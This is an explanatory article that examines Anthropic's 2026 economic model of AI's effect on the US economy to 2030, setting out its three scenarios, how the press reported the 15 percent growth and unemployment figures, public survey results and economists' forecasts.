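# Anthropic's scenario of 15 percent growth and mass unemployment by 2030

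## What Anthropic published in September 2026

On 9 September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI system Claude, published an economic model of the United States that runs to the start of 2030. The model converts assumptions about AI, such as how much work it can do and how widely people use it, into figures for output, pay and unemployment. Anthropic's economists ran it on three sets of assumptions, the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios. At the end of the extreme scenario, the economy is growing by 15 percent a year and nearly one in five knowledge workers has no job. Two days later, Euronews published *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026). That combination would be unusual, because mass unemployment normally comes with a slump.

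Anthropic published a technical report and an interactive web page. The report, Korinek, Jones and colleagues' *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), is the longer of the two and contains the equations, the basis for each parameter and the results. The web page is the Econ Scenario Explorer, version 1.0. Its text, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, explains the scenarios in plain language. Visitors can also enter their own expectations about AI's capabilities, adoption, autonomy and effect on productivity, and about how long people need to find new work, and see the 2030 economy those expectations imply.

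Five economists wrote the report: Anton Korinek, Charles I. Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory. Its treatment of innovation is based on Jones's 1995 model of growth through research. The Anthropic Institute, a body within the company, issued the report as a working paper, with the usual academic notice on the first page that the authors' views do not necessarily represent those of Anthropic or the institute. "Anthropic says" is therefore a little loose as a way to attribute the report's claims. It fits the explorer better, since Anthropic published that page in its own name and presents the findings there as "we find".

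Anthropic also names 18 outside economists who commented on a draft, among them Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Emi Nakamura and David Romer. It did not ask them to endorse the conclusions, and being named does not mean that they did. Acemoglu's published estimate of AI's effect on GDP is slightly below even the modest scenario. Several reviewers pointed out that AI may raise the returns to capital, so that more of the gains go to its owners, and several that pay in the occupations AI affects most may diverge from pay elsewhere. Anthropic changed the model in response, and the scenarios now include both effects. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

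### The economic terms

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, and economic growth is usually measured by how fast GDP rises after inflation. US GDP is a little over $30 trillion. In 1999, the fastest year of the dot-com boom, it grew by 4.7 percent.

Most of the model's results are comparisons with an imaginary economy in which AI has no effect. On this no-AI path, GDP grows 2 percent a year, with 1.67 points from rising output per worker and 0.33 from a growing labor force. By the start of 2030, that economy is 12.7 percent larger than it was in 2024. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, GDP at that date is 32.4 percent higher than on the no-AI path, which makes it 49 percent higher than in 2024. Anthropic puts this GDP at $44.4 trillion in 2025 prices; without AI it would be about $33.5 trillion.

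The unemployment rate is the share of the labor force (people who have a job or are looking for one) that has no job. The model starts from a normal rate of 3.8 percent and divides workers into two groups. The first group, knowledge workers, has management, professional, sales and office jobs, which the technical report calls "cognitive occupations". These workers make up 62.4 percent of American employment, and their normal unemployment rate is 2.9 percent. The second group is all other workers, in jobs such as construction, care and transport, whose tasks AI does not affect in the model.

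Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labor and capital (the machines, buildings, computers and other equipment people work with). Economists calculate its growth by subtracting the contributions of extra workers and extra capital from GDP growth, weighting each by its share of income. On the no-AI path, labor earns 60 percent of income and grows 0.33 percent a year, which contributes 0.2 points of growth. Capital earns 40 percent and grows 2 percent a year, which contributes 0.8 points. The remaining 1 point is TFP growth. In the extreme scenario, TFP growth reaches 7.3 percent a year.

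The 60 percent in that sum is the labor share, the fraction of national income that workers receive as pay. The rest is the capital share, which goes to the owners of capital. Sixty percent is a conventional figure for the United States, but measures vary. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* puts the workers' share at a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter. For the scenarios, the change from the starting point matters more than the level.

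### The three scenarios in 2030

All three scenarios begin from the same estimates of how much work AI affected, and how widely people used it, in mid-2026. Almost all of the divergence between them comes after 2027. At the start of 2030 they look like this:

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, percent above the no-AI path | 0 | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
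| GDP growth, percent per year | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| Unemployment, all workers, percent | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| Unemployment, knowledge workers, percent | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
| Labor share, percent of income | 60.0 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |

In the modest scenario, AI adds as much to the economy over about four years as ordinary growth would add in ten months. Anthropic compares this to the effect of the internet. The substantial scenario is unusual by American standards, with growth in its last year above the 1999 figure, but unemployment stays unremarkable. In the extreme scenario, growth and unemployment among knowledge workers are both far outside historical experience.

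From the second scenario to the third, growth in the final year roughly triples, and the increase in knowledge workers' unemployment goes from 1.6 percentage points to 15. Both halves of the Euronews headline describe the third scenario, in the last column of the table, rather than what the model gives for AI in general.

### What the 15 percent means

The 15 percent is growth over the twelve months to January 2030, not an average for the period. In the extreme scenario, GDP at the start of 2030 is 40 percent above its mid-2026 level, which comes to roughly 10 percent a year over three and a half years. Before the final year, GDP grows about 20 percent in two and a half years, or between 7 and 8 percent a year. That is about half the headline rate, though it would still be extraordinary for the United States.

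Korinek and colleagues state growth rates as log changes, which can be added across successive years. At ordinary growth rates, a log change is almost the same as an everyday percentage, but a rate of 15.4 means that output in January 2030 would be between 16 and 17 percent larger than in January 2029. The headline figure therefore slightly understates growth in that last year, though it overstates growth in the years before it.

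In the substantial scenario, the average growth rate also differs from the final one. Anthropic's explorer page describes an economy growing at twice its normal rate of 2 percent. That fits the average from mid-2026 onward, which is roughly 4 percent, but the table gives a final rate of 5.4 percent. For the extreme scenario, the same page gives only the final-year figure, so the two descriptions aren't directly comparable.

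Anthropic made a more consequential slip about doubling times on the explorer page, where it wrote that growth of 15 percent a year is "leading the economy to double in size every 4.5 years". In the technical report, Korinek and colleagues write only that income per person would double every five years if the 15.4 percent rate were sustained, compared with 35 years over the past century. The explorer page's arithmetic is right for an economy that keeps growing at that rate, but the model stops at the start of 2030, after one year at 15 percent, with GDP up by 40 percent. Korinek and colleagues chose not to extend it further, largely because it leaves out advances in robotics.

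### What "nearly one in five" means

The 17.9 percent unemployment rate is for people who began in knowledge occupations. Among all workers, the rate is 11.9 percent, or about one in eight. Unemployment falls in the other occupations because employers there are hiring. The report's figures imply a rate of around 4 percent for that group, compared with a normal 5.4 percent.

The group of knowledge workers is much wider than "office workers", the phrase Euronews used in the summary under its headline. It includes teachers, doctors, nurses and shop assistants, along with programmers and accountants. The model counts nurses in the group that AI displaces, yet on the explorer page Anthropic names nursing and electrical work as jobs that a displaced programmer might move into because they are less exposed to AI. The authors acknowledge that any division of the whole workforce into two groups will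 have cases like this. "One in five" is therefore an average over occupations with very different prospects.

The model's unemployment rate also differs from the official statistic because the model assumes that everyone who loses a job keeps looking for another, and so counts as unemployed until hired. Many people who lose a job instead retire, return to education or stop looking, and the official rate excludes them. Korinek and colleagues note that movements into and out of the labor force have historically accounted for much of the shift of people between occupations. With the same loss of jobs, the official unemployment rate could therefore be lower than 11.9 percent without the people who lost them being any better off.

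Even so, 11.9 percent would be very high. The paper compares it with peaks of slightly under 10 percent after the global financial crisis and about 8 percent during the Covid-19 recession. Those are annual averages, which smooth over the short spike in the spring of 2020. "Mass unemployment" is a fair name for such a rate, though it doesn't mean that a fifth of the country would be out of work.

Both numbers cover only the United States and depend on extreme assumptions: by 2030, AI performs nearly half of today's knowledge work, does 90 percent of that by itself, and creates no new tasks for people. The authors attach no probability to this scenario. In the model, American GDP would grow by about 15 percent in the last year before 2030, and about 18 percent of knowledge workers, or 12 percent of all workers, would then be unemployed.

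### How the press reported it

Euronews kept the word "could" in its headline, which presented the scenario as a possibility, but left out the country, the group of workers and the two milder scenarios. The summary underneath included all three, with "office workers" in place of knowledge workers. However, it gave growth as 15 percent a year without indicating that the figure applies to a single year, so even a careful reader could conclude that growth would stay at that rate for several years.

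Axios avoided that problem by reporting levels, and its story lost less of the original than the other early stories did. It reported GDP as 32 percent larger and unemployment as nearly 12 percent in the extreme scenario, alongside the matching figures for the other two scenarios. It used the unemployment rate for all workers, which is what most readers take "unemployment" to mean. Axios also listed several of the model's omissions and quoted McCrory as saying the scenarios are "not predetermined".

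In the Fortune article *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, Nolan (2026) wrote that Anthropic was not saying which future was more likely. She also repeated the claim that the economy would double every four and a half years, again without the condition. It is hard to blame her for this omission, because Anthropic's own text also left the condition out.

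NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* used a different pair of figures, which are consistent with the technical report. NPR reported that in the extreme case, nearly 14 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI and less than half of them find new ones. The first figure seems to count everyone displaced from knowledge work, including those who have since found other jobs, as a share of all workers. In the technical report, employment in knowledge occupations falls by 21.5 percent. Those occupations make up about 62 percent of the workforce, so the drop equals about 13 percent of all workers. Unemployment among all workers rises by about 8 points, so most of the displaced are still searching. NPR also reported that GDP grows at more than seven times its current pace, which compares the final year's 15.4 percent growth with the 2 percent that the model assumes without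 AI.

Other headlines turned the scenarios into findings or warnings. In its full headline, Tom's Guide followed *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030* with the present-tense claim that the economy "gets 32% richer while workers get left behind". The article stated the assumptions behind the numbers, but even under those assumptions the headline is wrong about a large part of the workforce, since pay outside the knowledge occupations ends up 34 percent above the no-AI path. Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* (2026) presented the scenarios as a warning, although the authors had offered them as a way of comparing assumptions.

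Gizmodo's *Anthropic Builds Model to Predict Economy in 2030* gave the figures furthest from the published scenarios, describing an extreme end with an economy 50 percent larger than today's and unemployment of nearly 30 percent. The first figure is close to the one in the extreme scenario, if "today" means 2024. The second is two and a half times that scenario's rate. It most likely comes from pushing the explorer's settings to their limits, since Gizmodo gave zero adoption of AI as the limit in the other direction. It is not part of any of the three scenarios, and the paper expressly rejects the word "predict" for all of them.

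## How likely Anthropic and others think this future is

A forecast is a statement of what someone expects to happen, preferably with a date and a probability so that others can check it later. A scenario is an account of what would follow if certain assumptions held, and its reasoning can be good even if the assumptions never come true. A warning is a call to prepare for something bad, and it can be reasonable even at quite low odds, just as people insure a house without expecting it to burn down.

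Korinek and colleagues write that the scenarios from Anthropic's model are "not predictions, and we attach no probabilities to them". The model calculates output and unemployment from assumptions about what share of the country's work AI can do by 2030 and how widely employers use it. The likelihood of the published figures depends on how likely both assumptions are to hold and on whether the model is right about their effects. Korinek and colleagues don't put a number on either.

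This makes the word "could" in the Euronews headline ambiguous. It may mean only that some set of assumptions leads to 15 percent growth and mass unemployment, which is true. It may also mean that present evidence does not exclude that outcome, and the authors agree, concluding that nobody can rule out any of the three scenarios today. But many readers will take "could" to mean that the chance is large enough to worry about, and the technical report does not address that. Its contents are consistent with a chance of 1 percent or 40 percent.

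Korinek and colleagues compare the scenarios with published estimates. The modest scenario is close to the estimates of Acemoglu and the OECD, and the substantial one resembles forecasts that banks and consultancies such as Goldman Sachs and McKinsey issued in 2023. The extreme scenario, the one in the headline, goes well beyond all of these. The work closest to it consists mostly of other scenarios rather than economists' forecasts: studies of an economy in which AI can do practically everything people do, and *AI 2027*, a narrative of very fast AI progress from the AI Futures Project.

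### What Amodei and McCrory have predicted

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described much the same future sixteen months before the model came out. In a May 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. He also imagined an economy that grows 10 percent a year while 20 percent of people have no job.

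At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei again raised the possibility of high growth with high unemployment. He said that growth of 5 to 10 percent together with 10 percent unemployment was possible, and that "it's just never happened that way before", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth and Unemployment*. Six days later he published "The Adolescence of Technology", which Kahn (2026) described as a warning about AI's imminent risks in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*. The growth figure in the essay was 10 to 20 percent, according to Wallstreetcn's *Human civilization faces the most severe test!* (2026).

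The extreme scenario, with 15 percent growth and 11.9 percent unemployment among all workers, falls within the widest of these ranges. This overlap doesn't independently support Amodei, because his company's economists chose the assumptions behind the scenario. It is also harder to get the two figures he gave in Davos from the model. The substantial scenario has 5.4 percent growth but only 4.6 percent unemployment, so 10 percent unemployment at that rate of growth would require AI to put many more people out of work for each dollar of extra output.

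Amodei's statements give dates and ranges but no probabilities, only words like "could" and "possible." If unemployment is 5 percent in May 2030, that won't disprove his claim that it could have reached 15 percent. His statements are better read as warnings, which is how he has presented them. "The first step is warn," he told Axios. In a June 2026 essay quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that he was not trying to be a "prophet of doom" and wanted governments and companies to have the best chance to adapt.

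His emphasis has also varied. In May 2026 he said companies could use AI to do the same work with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or to do more with the resources they have (Fortune, 2026). A month later he was gloomier, saying that "significant enduring job loss" may be an intrinsic property of a technology that broadly replicates human thinking (Business Today, 2026). Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), published the same month, made a similar point about displacement but added "though we cannot say how much". Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* sets out responses to several levels of unemployment, including 10 percent, which a government can plan for without knowing how likely they are.

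The clearest forecast from inside Anthropic weighs against this scenario. In July 2026 McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and a co-author of the technical report, wrote that he did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later. Anyone can check that claim in the summer of 2027. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, saw a "sharp tension" between McCrory's essay and Amodei's warnings.

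Amodei's and McCrory's forecasts hardly conflict on dates. Amodei's five years run to the spring of 2030, and McCrory was writing about the period to mid-2027. Both can be right if unemployment jumps in the three years after that, and the extreme scenario does put most of its effects after 2027. A calm labor market next summer would confirm McCrory's forecast but provide very little evidence about which scenario the country is in. It would also leave less time for Amodei's forecast to come true. The early end of his range has already passed, with unemployment at 4.2 percent in June 2026.

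They differ more over what AI does to a job. Lichtenberg reported that Amodei, in his January essay, called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". McCrory stressed how uneven its abilities are. No occupation in the Labor Department's database has all its tasks handled by Claude, and complex work still needs people to direct the system and catch its errors. Lichtenberg argued that if AI were already replacing workers wholesale, unemployment in the most exposed occupations should have risen relative to others, and McCrory found that it had not. But McCrory also wrote that standard economic models allow for something much more dramatic if AI begins to automate innovation itself. Anthropic sets nearly the same condition on the explorer page, where it writes that the extreme scenario would probably require AI systems that improve themselves.

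### What 10,980 Americans expect

Anthropic also asked the public, through the polling company Morning Consult, which surveyed 10,980 American adults between 11 and 23 August 2026 after three pilot rounds of about 2,000 people each. Korinek and colleagues weighted the answers by age, gender, education, race, region and income to make the sample resemble the adult population.

The questionnaire had five parts, one for each of the main inputs to the model:

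- **Capability.** When will AI be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional? The tasks ran from routine business emails, through bookkeeping, tax returns, commercial contracts and software, to a publishable scientific study, an online business with no employees and a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.
- **Adoption.** Of the tasks AI can do, what share will people regularly use it for at work?
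- **Automation.** For five of the eight tasks, will AI work alone, do most of the work while people check it, help people who do most of it, or play no part?
- **Productivity.** How long does a task that suits AI take with it, compared with doing the task without it?
- **Finding new work.** If someone loses a job to AI in 2030 and has to change occupation, how many months will the search take?

Respondents were split on what AI could do. Just over half thought it could already write routine business emails as well as a professional, and 19 percent thought it never would. Twenty-four percent thought AI could already build and maintain a working software product, and 58 percent expected it to by 2030. Thirty-nine percent expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and 40 percent said it never would.

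The economists then turned each person's answers into numbers for the model. They used the number of tasks a person expected AI to master by 2030 to calculate AI's reach, the fraction of the economy's tasks, weighted by pay, that AI affects. They assumed that AI that mastered all eight tasks would reach 95 percent of knowledge work, because people must do the rest in person. They then multiplied the result by 0.62, because knowledge workers make up only 62 percent of employment. For someone who ticked six of the eight tasks, AI's reach was therefore 6/8 × 0.95 × 0.62, or 0.44.

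For adoption, they used the middle of the range each respondent chose. To calculate the automation share, the fraction of AI's work that it does alone, they counted "AI does it alone" as 1 and "AI does most of it" as 0.5. The gain per task is the logarithm of the reported speed-up. They converted the reported months of searching into a search discount, which measures how effective it is to look for work outside one's own occupation group. A lower discount means that switching is harder. Three months, which respondents had been told was the normal length of a search, corresponds to the normal value of 0.17, and six months corresponds to half that.

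| Input for 2030 | Median answer | Middle half of answers | Modest / substantial / extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.44 | 0.20 to 0.59 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.5 |
| Adoption | 0.40 | 0.22 to 0.61 | 0.2 / 0.4 / 0.6 |
| Automation share | 0.47 | 0.25 to 0.65 | 0.50 / 0.75 / 0.90 |
| Gain per task | 0.44 | 0.09 to 1.02 | 0.30 / 0.45 / 0.80 |
| Search discount | 0.064 | 0.025 to 0.111 | 0.17 / 0.08 / 0.04 |

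The median answers don't all match any one scenario. The median for reach is close to the extreme scenario, and the medians for adoption and the gain per task match the substantial one. The median for automation is slightly below even the modest scenario. The typical respondent expected a search for a new occupation to take about eight months, between the substantial and extreme values.

Respondents' answers varied widely. About 30 percent thought AI saves no time on a task that suits it, while 49 percent thought it cuts the time by at least half. The 75th percentile for reach is 0.59, the highest value the scale allows, which means at least a quarter of respondents expected AI to master every task on which they gave an opinion.

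To see what these answers imply for the economy, Korinek and colleagues ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who had answered all five questions about 2030. Of the 10,980 people in the sample, only those randomly assigned to questions about 2030 rather than 2027 could be included. If the assignment split the sample evenly, about six in ten of those asked about 2030 answered all five questions.

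Across the 3,259 respondents, the median results were GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path, growth of 5.3 percent a year and unemployment of 4.6 percent among all workers. For the middle half, the GDP gain ranged from 3 to 19 percent, growth from 3 to 10 percent and unemployment from 4 to 6 percent. Even at the upper quartile, unemployment is about half the level in the extreme scenario. Anthropic reports on the explorer page that around 10 percent of respondents have views in line with that scenario.

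The figures of 8.6 percent more GDP and 4.6 percent unemployment were calculated with the model from respondents' opinions about AI and job searches. No respondent predicted them, and someone who ticked seven tasks and expected wide adoption might be surprised by the model's results. The 10 percent figure is the share of people whose best guesses resemble the extreme scenario. It is not a probability, and respondents did not say how sure they were.

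Some of the conversions are also shaky. The productivity question asked about "today's AI" and people's own experience, but the model uses the answer as the gain in 2030. Respondents who expect AI to improve had no way to say so, so the gain may be too low. Reach has a larger problem, which may make it too high. The survey also asked people in knowledge occupations how much of their own working time goes to tasks that AI will do equally well by 2030. Their median answer was 27 percent, compared with 71 percent from the list of eight tasks. Using 27 percent would lower reach to about 0.17, below the modest scenario. People evidently find it easier to believe that AI will do someone else's work, and how closely public opinion resembles the substantial scenario depends heavily on which question is used.

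The survey also did not cover every setting in the model. For those it left out, including the number of new tasks created for people, the economists used the substantial scenario's values for every respondent. A respondent who thought AI would create no new tasks, as in the extreme scenario, could not express that view.

### Why one figure is 8.6 percent and the other is 10

On the explorer page, the typical respondent's answers imply a GDP gain of 10 percent, against 8.6 percent in the technical report, probably because the two figures were calculated in a different order. For the 8.6 percent, the economists ran the model for each person and took the median of the results. The explorer page probably takes the median answer to each question first and then runs the model once. The two methods give different numbers because the model in effect multiplies reach, adoption and the gain per task.

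For example, suppose one person puts reach at 0.2 and adoption at 0.9, a second puts them at 0.5 and 0.2, and a third puts them at 0.8 and 0.5. The median for each input is 0.5, and multiplying the two medians gives 0.25. But multiplying each person's own estimates gives 0.18, 0.10 and 0.40, and the median of those products is 0.18.

The simplified equations in the paper's appendix allow a rough check of the explorer's figure, though the authors did not publish this calculation. With the median answers from the table and the substantial scenario's values for everything else, average pay rises by nearly 5 percent and the labor share falls by about 6 percent. Output per worker equals average pay divided by the labor share, so it rises by about 11 percent. The simplified equations slightly overestimate the gain, partly because they leave out unemployment. For the substantial scenario, they give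 a gain of 9.2 percent, compared with 8.3 percent in the full model. Subtracting a similar amount here leaves about 10 percent, which matches the explorer's figure.

The 8.6 percent figure is the median of real people's results, while the 10 percent figure is the result for a hypothetical person who gives the median answer to every question.

### What economists and forecasters expect

Other researchers have asked people for probabilities. The most detailed survey is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 people working at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" (people who have predicted unusually accurately in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. They spent an average of about eight hours on the survey.

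Each respondent divided a 100 percent probability among three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers, and robots can help in any home or factory. This goes beyond Anthropic's extreme scenario, which leaves robots out. The average economist gave the rapid description a 14 percent chance, the superforecasters 12.6 percent and the public 18.1 percent.

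The economists expected far milder effects than those in the extreme scenario. Even assuming rapid AI progress, they forecast median growth of 3.3 percent a year from 2025 to 2029. The superforecasters and the AI specialists both had a median of 3.7 percent. When forecasts did not assume a particular path for AI, every group's median was about 2.5 percent.

These are five-year averages, so the right comparison is with average growth in Anthropic's extreme scenario over the same five years, not with 15 percent. That average is between 6 and 8 percent a year, depending on whether one compares annual totals or the start and end points. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts for a world of rapid AI progress, and the combined forecast gave a 90 percent chance that growth would average less than 6.4 percent. The economists put the chance of average growth above 10 percent in that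 world at 1.5 percent, and the superforecasters put it at 3.4 percent.

Multiplying a 14 percent chance of rapid progress by a 10 percent chance of growth above 6.4 percent gives a little over 1 percent. This estimate is crude because it leaves out fast growth by any other route, and because people who expect rapid AI progress may also expect more growth from it, which would raise the number. But it is the right order of magnitude for what these economists believed last winter about growth alone, without the mass unemployment that the scenario also includes.

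The economists' forecast for jobs is closer to Anthropic's scenario than the unemployment rates suggest. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, puts unemployment at 6 percent in the rapid case, half of Anthropic's 11.9 percent. But the economists also expected people to leave the labor force. They forecast that 59.1 percent of adults would have a job or be looking for one in 2030 if progress is rapid, compared with 61 percent in their ordinary forecast. Together with the unemployment figures, this means about 4 percent fewer people would be working than in the ordinary forecast. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, about 8 percent fewer people would be working, and the model counts all of them as unemployed because it assumes nobody stops looking for work.

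So the economists would mainly dispute the growth in the extreme scenario. On average they gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61 percent chance. But in explaining their forecasts they pointed out that earlier technologies, such as electricity and the personal computer, took decades to raise productivity, and that power plants and data centers take years to build. Some added that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they had different views of how fast AI would improve. Some of this doubt concerns adoption, which the survey left open. Anthropic's extreme scenario assumes wide adoption, so an economist could accept the model's arithmetic and still think the outcome very unlikely.

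The survey has weaknesses. The researchers invited 4,866 experts and ended up with 121, and only two of the 69 economists came from the group reserved for very well-known names. It also closed at the end of February 2026, about six months before Anthropic published its model, and six months is a long time in this field. In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists a simpler question about AI and jobs, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Half expected no net change, five expected net losses and three expected net growth. The summary gives no sizes or dates, so a "net loss" could be anything from a negligible decline to the extreme scenario.

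These surveys help explain why some of the economists who reviewed Anthropic's draft called the extreme scenario a thought experiment. A thought experiment has to be coherent but need not be likely enough to plan for, whereas people normally draw up scenarios because they think some version of them might happen. Most of the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed would probably agree with the reviewers about the growth figures. Korinek and colleagues chose the word "scenario" and recommend preparing for disruption, which suggests that they take the possibility more seriously, though they decline to estimate its probability.

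### "We Must Act Now"

Many economists who would not forecast such an outcome have signed a warning about it. On 13 July 2026, two months before the model appeared, a group of economists and AI researchers released a short statement calling for urgent preparation for AI's economic effects. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Tom Cunningham and Anton Korinek as the organizers. Korinek is also the lead author of Anthropic's technical report. More than 200 people signed at first, including 16 Nobel laureates. Two days later, nearly 2,000 had signed, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

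The statement, printed in full in Lichtenberg (2026), *'We are driving in the fog'*, makes three points. The first is that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years. The second is that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with large-scale job losses among the risks and major gains in living standards among the opportunities. The third is that economists, policymakers and technology leaders should therefore act now to understand and steer the change. The statement is hedged with "may" and "could", covers ten years rather than four, and gives no figures for growth or unemployment.

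This is why people with very different expectations could sign it. Acemoglu signed despite his low estimate of AI's effect on GDP, and told Fortune that recent advances had made him more worried about near-term disruption. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic did too, and McCrory signed the warning the same month he forecast no noticeable rise in unemployment from AI over the following year. Commenting on the statement, Korinek said that "it is extraordinarily difficult to anticipate what will happen next".

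## What AI would have to do by 2030

Anthropic uses five numbers to describe AI in each of its scenarios. The extreme scenario is only as believable as its five numbers, and some of them are much better supported by evidence than others.

### The five inputs in a nurse's job

In the model, a job is a bundle of tasks. Anthropic uses a nurse as its example. Some of her tasks, such as bathing patients, stay the same because AI can't do them. AI can help her draft discharge instructions or plan the shift's care schedule, which economists call augmentation. It may automate a few tasks completely, such as charting patients' vitals or ordering supplies. AI also creates new tasks, such as checking how well an AI system sorts incoming patients by urgency.

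A task is a type of work, and an instance is one performance of it. Charting vitals is a task, and every time a nurse somewhere in the country charts one patient's vitals, that is an instance. The five inputs are:

- **Reach (m):** the fraction of tasks that AI affects, weighted by pay before AI. Charting vitals can count toward reach even if most hospitals still do it by hand.
- **Adoption (d):** the fraction of instances of the affected tasks that people or companies actually perform with AI. If hospitals use AI for one charting in ten, adoption for that task is 0.10.
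- **Gain per task (a):** the productivity increase on an instance performed with AI, in logs. A gain of 0.30 makes the work 35 percent more productive. A gain of 0.80 makes it about 2.2 times as productive, which cuts the cost of the instance by 55 percent.
- **Automation share (ψ):** the fraction of AI-performed instances that are automated and not augmented.
- **New-task ratio (ρ):** the number of new tasks for people per task automated. At 0.5, one new task appears for every two that AI takes over. The model places all the new tasks in knowledge occupations.

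| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.14 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Adoption | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gain per task | 0.30, 0.35 or 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automation share | as in 2030 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| New-task ratio | as in 2030 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

The three mid-2026 gains are for the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios, in that order. The automation share and the new-task ratio stay constant throughout each scenario.

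### From 1.4 percent of the work to 30 percent

Multiplying reach by adoption gives the fraction of all task instances in the economy that AI performs, either alone or with a worker. In mid-2026 this is 0.14 × 0.10, or 1.4 percent. In the extreme scenario it is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent. All of that is knowledge work, so AI performs about 48 percent of knowledge work (0.30 / 0.624), 43 percent alone and 5 percent with a worker. AI performs 19 percent of knowledge work in the substantial scenario and 6 percent in the modest one.

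In the extreme scenario, the share of the economy's task instances that AI performs rises 21-fold in three and a half years, from 1.4 to 30 percent. Reach grows by a factor of 3.6 and adoption by a factor of 6, so more of the increase has to come from employers and workers using AI than from AI becoming able to do more. If reach grew as much as in the extreme scenario but adoption only rose to the modest scenario's 0.2, AI would perform 10 percent of task instances, less than the 12 percent in the substantial scenario.

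Korinek and colleagues assume that reach and adoption both follow an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then flattens as it nears a ceiling. For reach, the formula is

reach at time t = 0.624 / (1 + e^(−κ(t − t*)))

where 0.624 is the ceiling (all knowledge work), κ is the steepness of the curve and t* is the date at which reach is halfway to the ceiling. Adoption follows the same formula with a ceiling of 1, meaning every instance. Once the ceiling is known, two points are enough to determine the whole curve, and the economists use the mid-2026 value and the 2030 value. The path in between therefore follows from the choice of end point and isn't a separate finding about how fast AI spreads.

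With the extreme scenario's values, the formulas give this path:

| Date | Reach | Adoption | Percent of all task instances | Percent of knowledge work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Start of 2027 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 2.6 | 4 |
| Start of 2028 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 7.5 | 12 |
| Start of 2029 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 17 | 27 |
| Start of 2030 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 30 | 48 |

Almost half of the increase happens in 2029, which is a large part of why growth is so much faster that year than before. The table also shows that one could notice the country was on this path by the start of 2028, when AI would perform 7.5 percent of task instances in the extreme scenario and only 2.2 percent in the modest one.

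### What AI can do

The starting value for reach comes from a measure that Anthropic calls observed exposure. An occupation's score is the share of working time spent on tasks for which people use Claude significantly at work, with use counted at half weight when Claude only assists. The average is 0.22 in knowledge occupations, 0.01 in the others and 0.14 overall. Korinek and colleagues consider this conservative, because tasks with little use count as zero and the data are from late 2025. The measure uses Claude alone as a stand-in for AI assistants in general.

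The economists based the 2030 values on what AI could do, rather than on observed exposure, which measures what people use AI for. They used ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, first published in 2023, of which tasks a language model could feasibly speed up. The modest scenario's 0.2 is at the low end of these ratings, and the extreme scenario's 0.5 is near the high end. The ratings can be much higher than observed exposure. In computer and mathematical occupations, for example, they indicate that a language model could theoretically speed up 94 percent of tasks, while observed exposure was 33 percent.

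So part of the rise from 0.14 to 0.5 comes from switching measures. If reach means what AI can speed up, it may already be well above 0.14, and the extreme value is closer than it looks. But that doesn't make the whole scenario easier to achieve. If reach is already 0.3 and AI performs 1.4 percent of all task instances, adoption must be below 0.05 today and would have to grow 13-fold by 2030 instead of sixfold.

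The extreme scenario also requires AI to do more than speed up tasks. A reach of 0.5 is 80 percent of knowledge work, and Anthropic describes AI in that scenario as more productive than humans at the vast majority of knowledge-work tasks. A better test is whether AI can deliver finished work that a customer would accept. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 percent.

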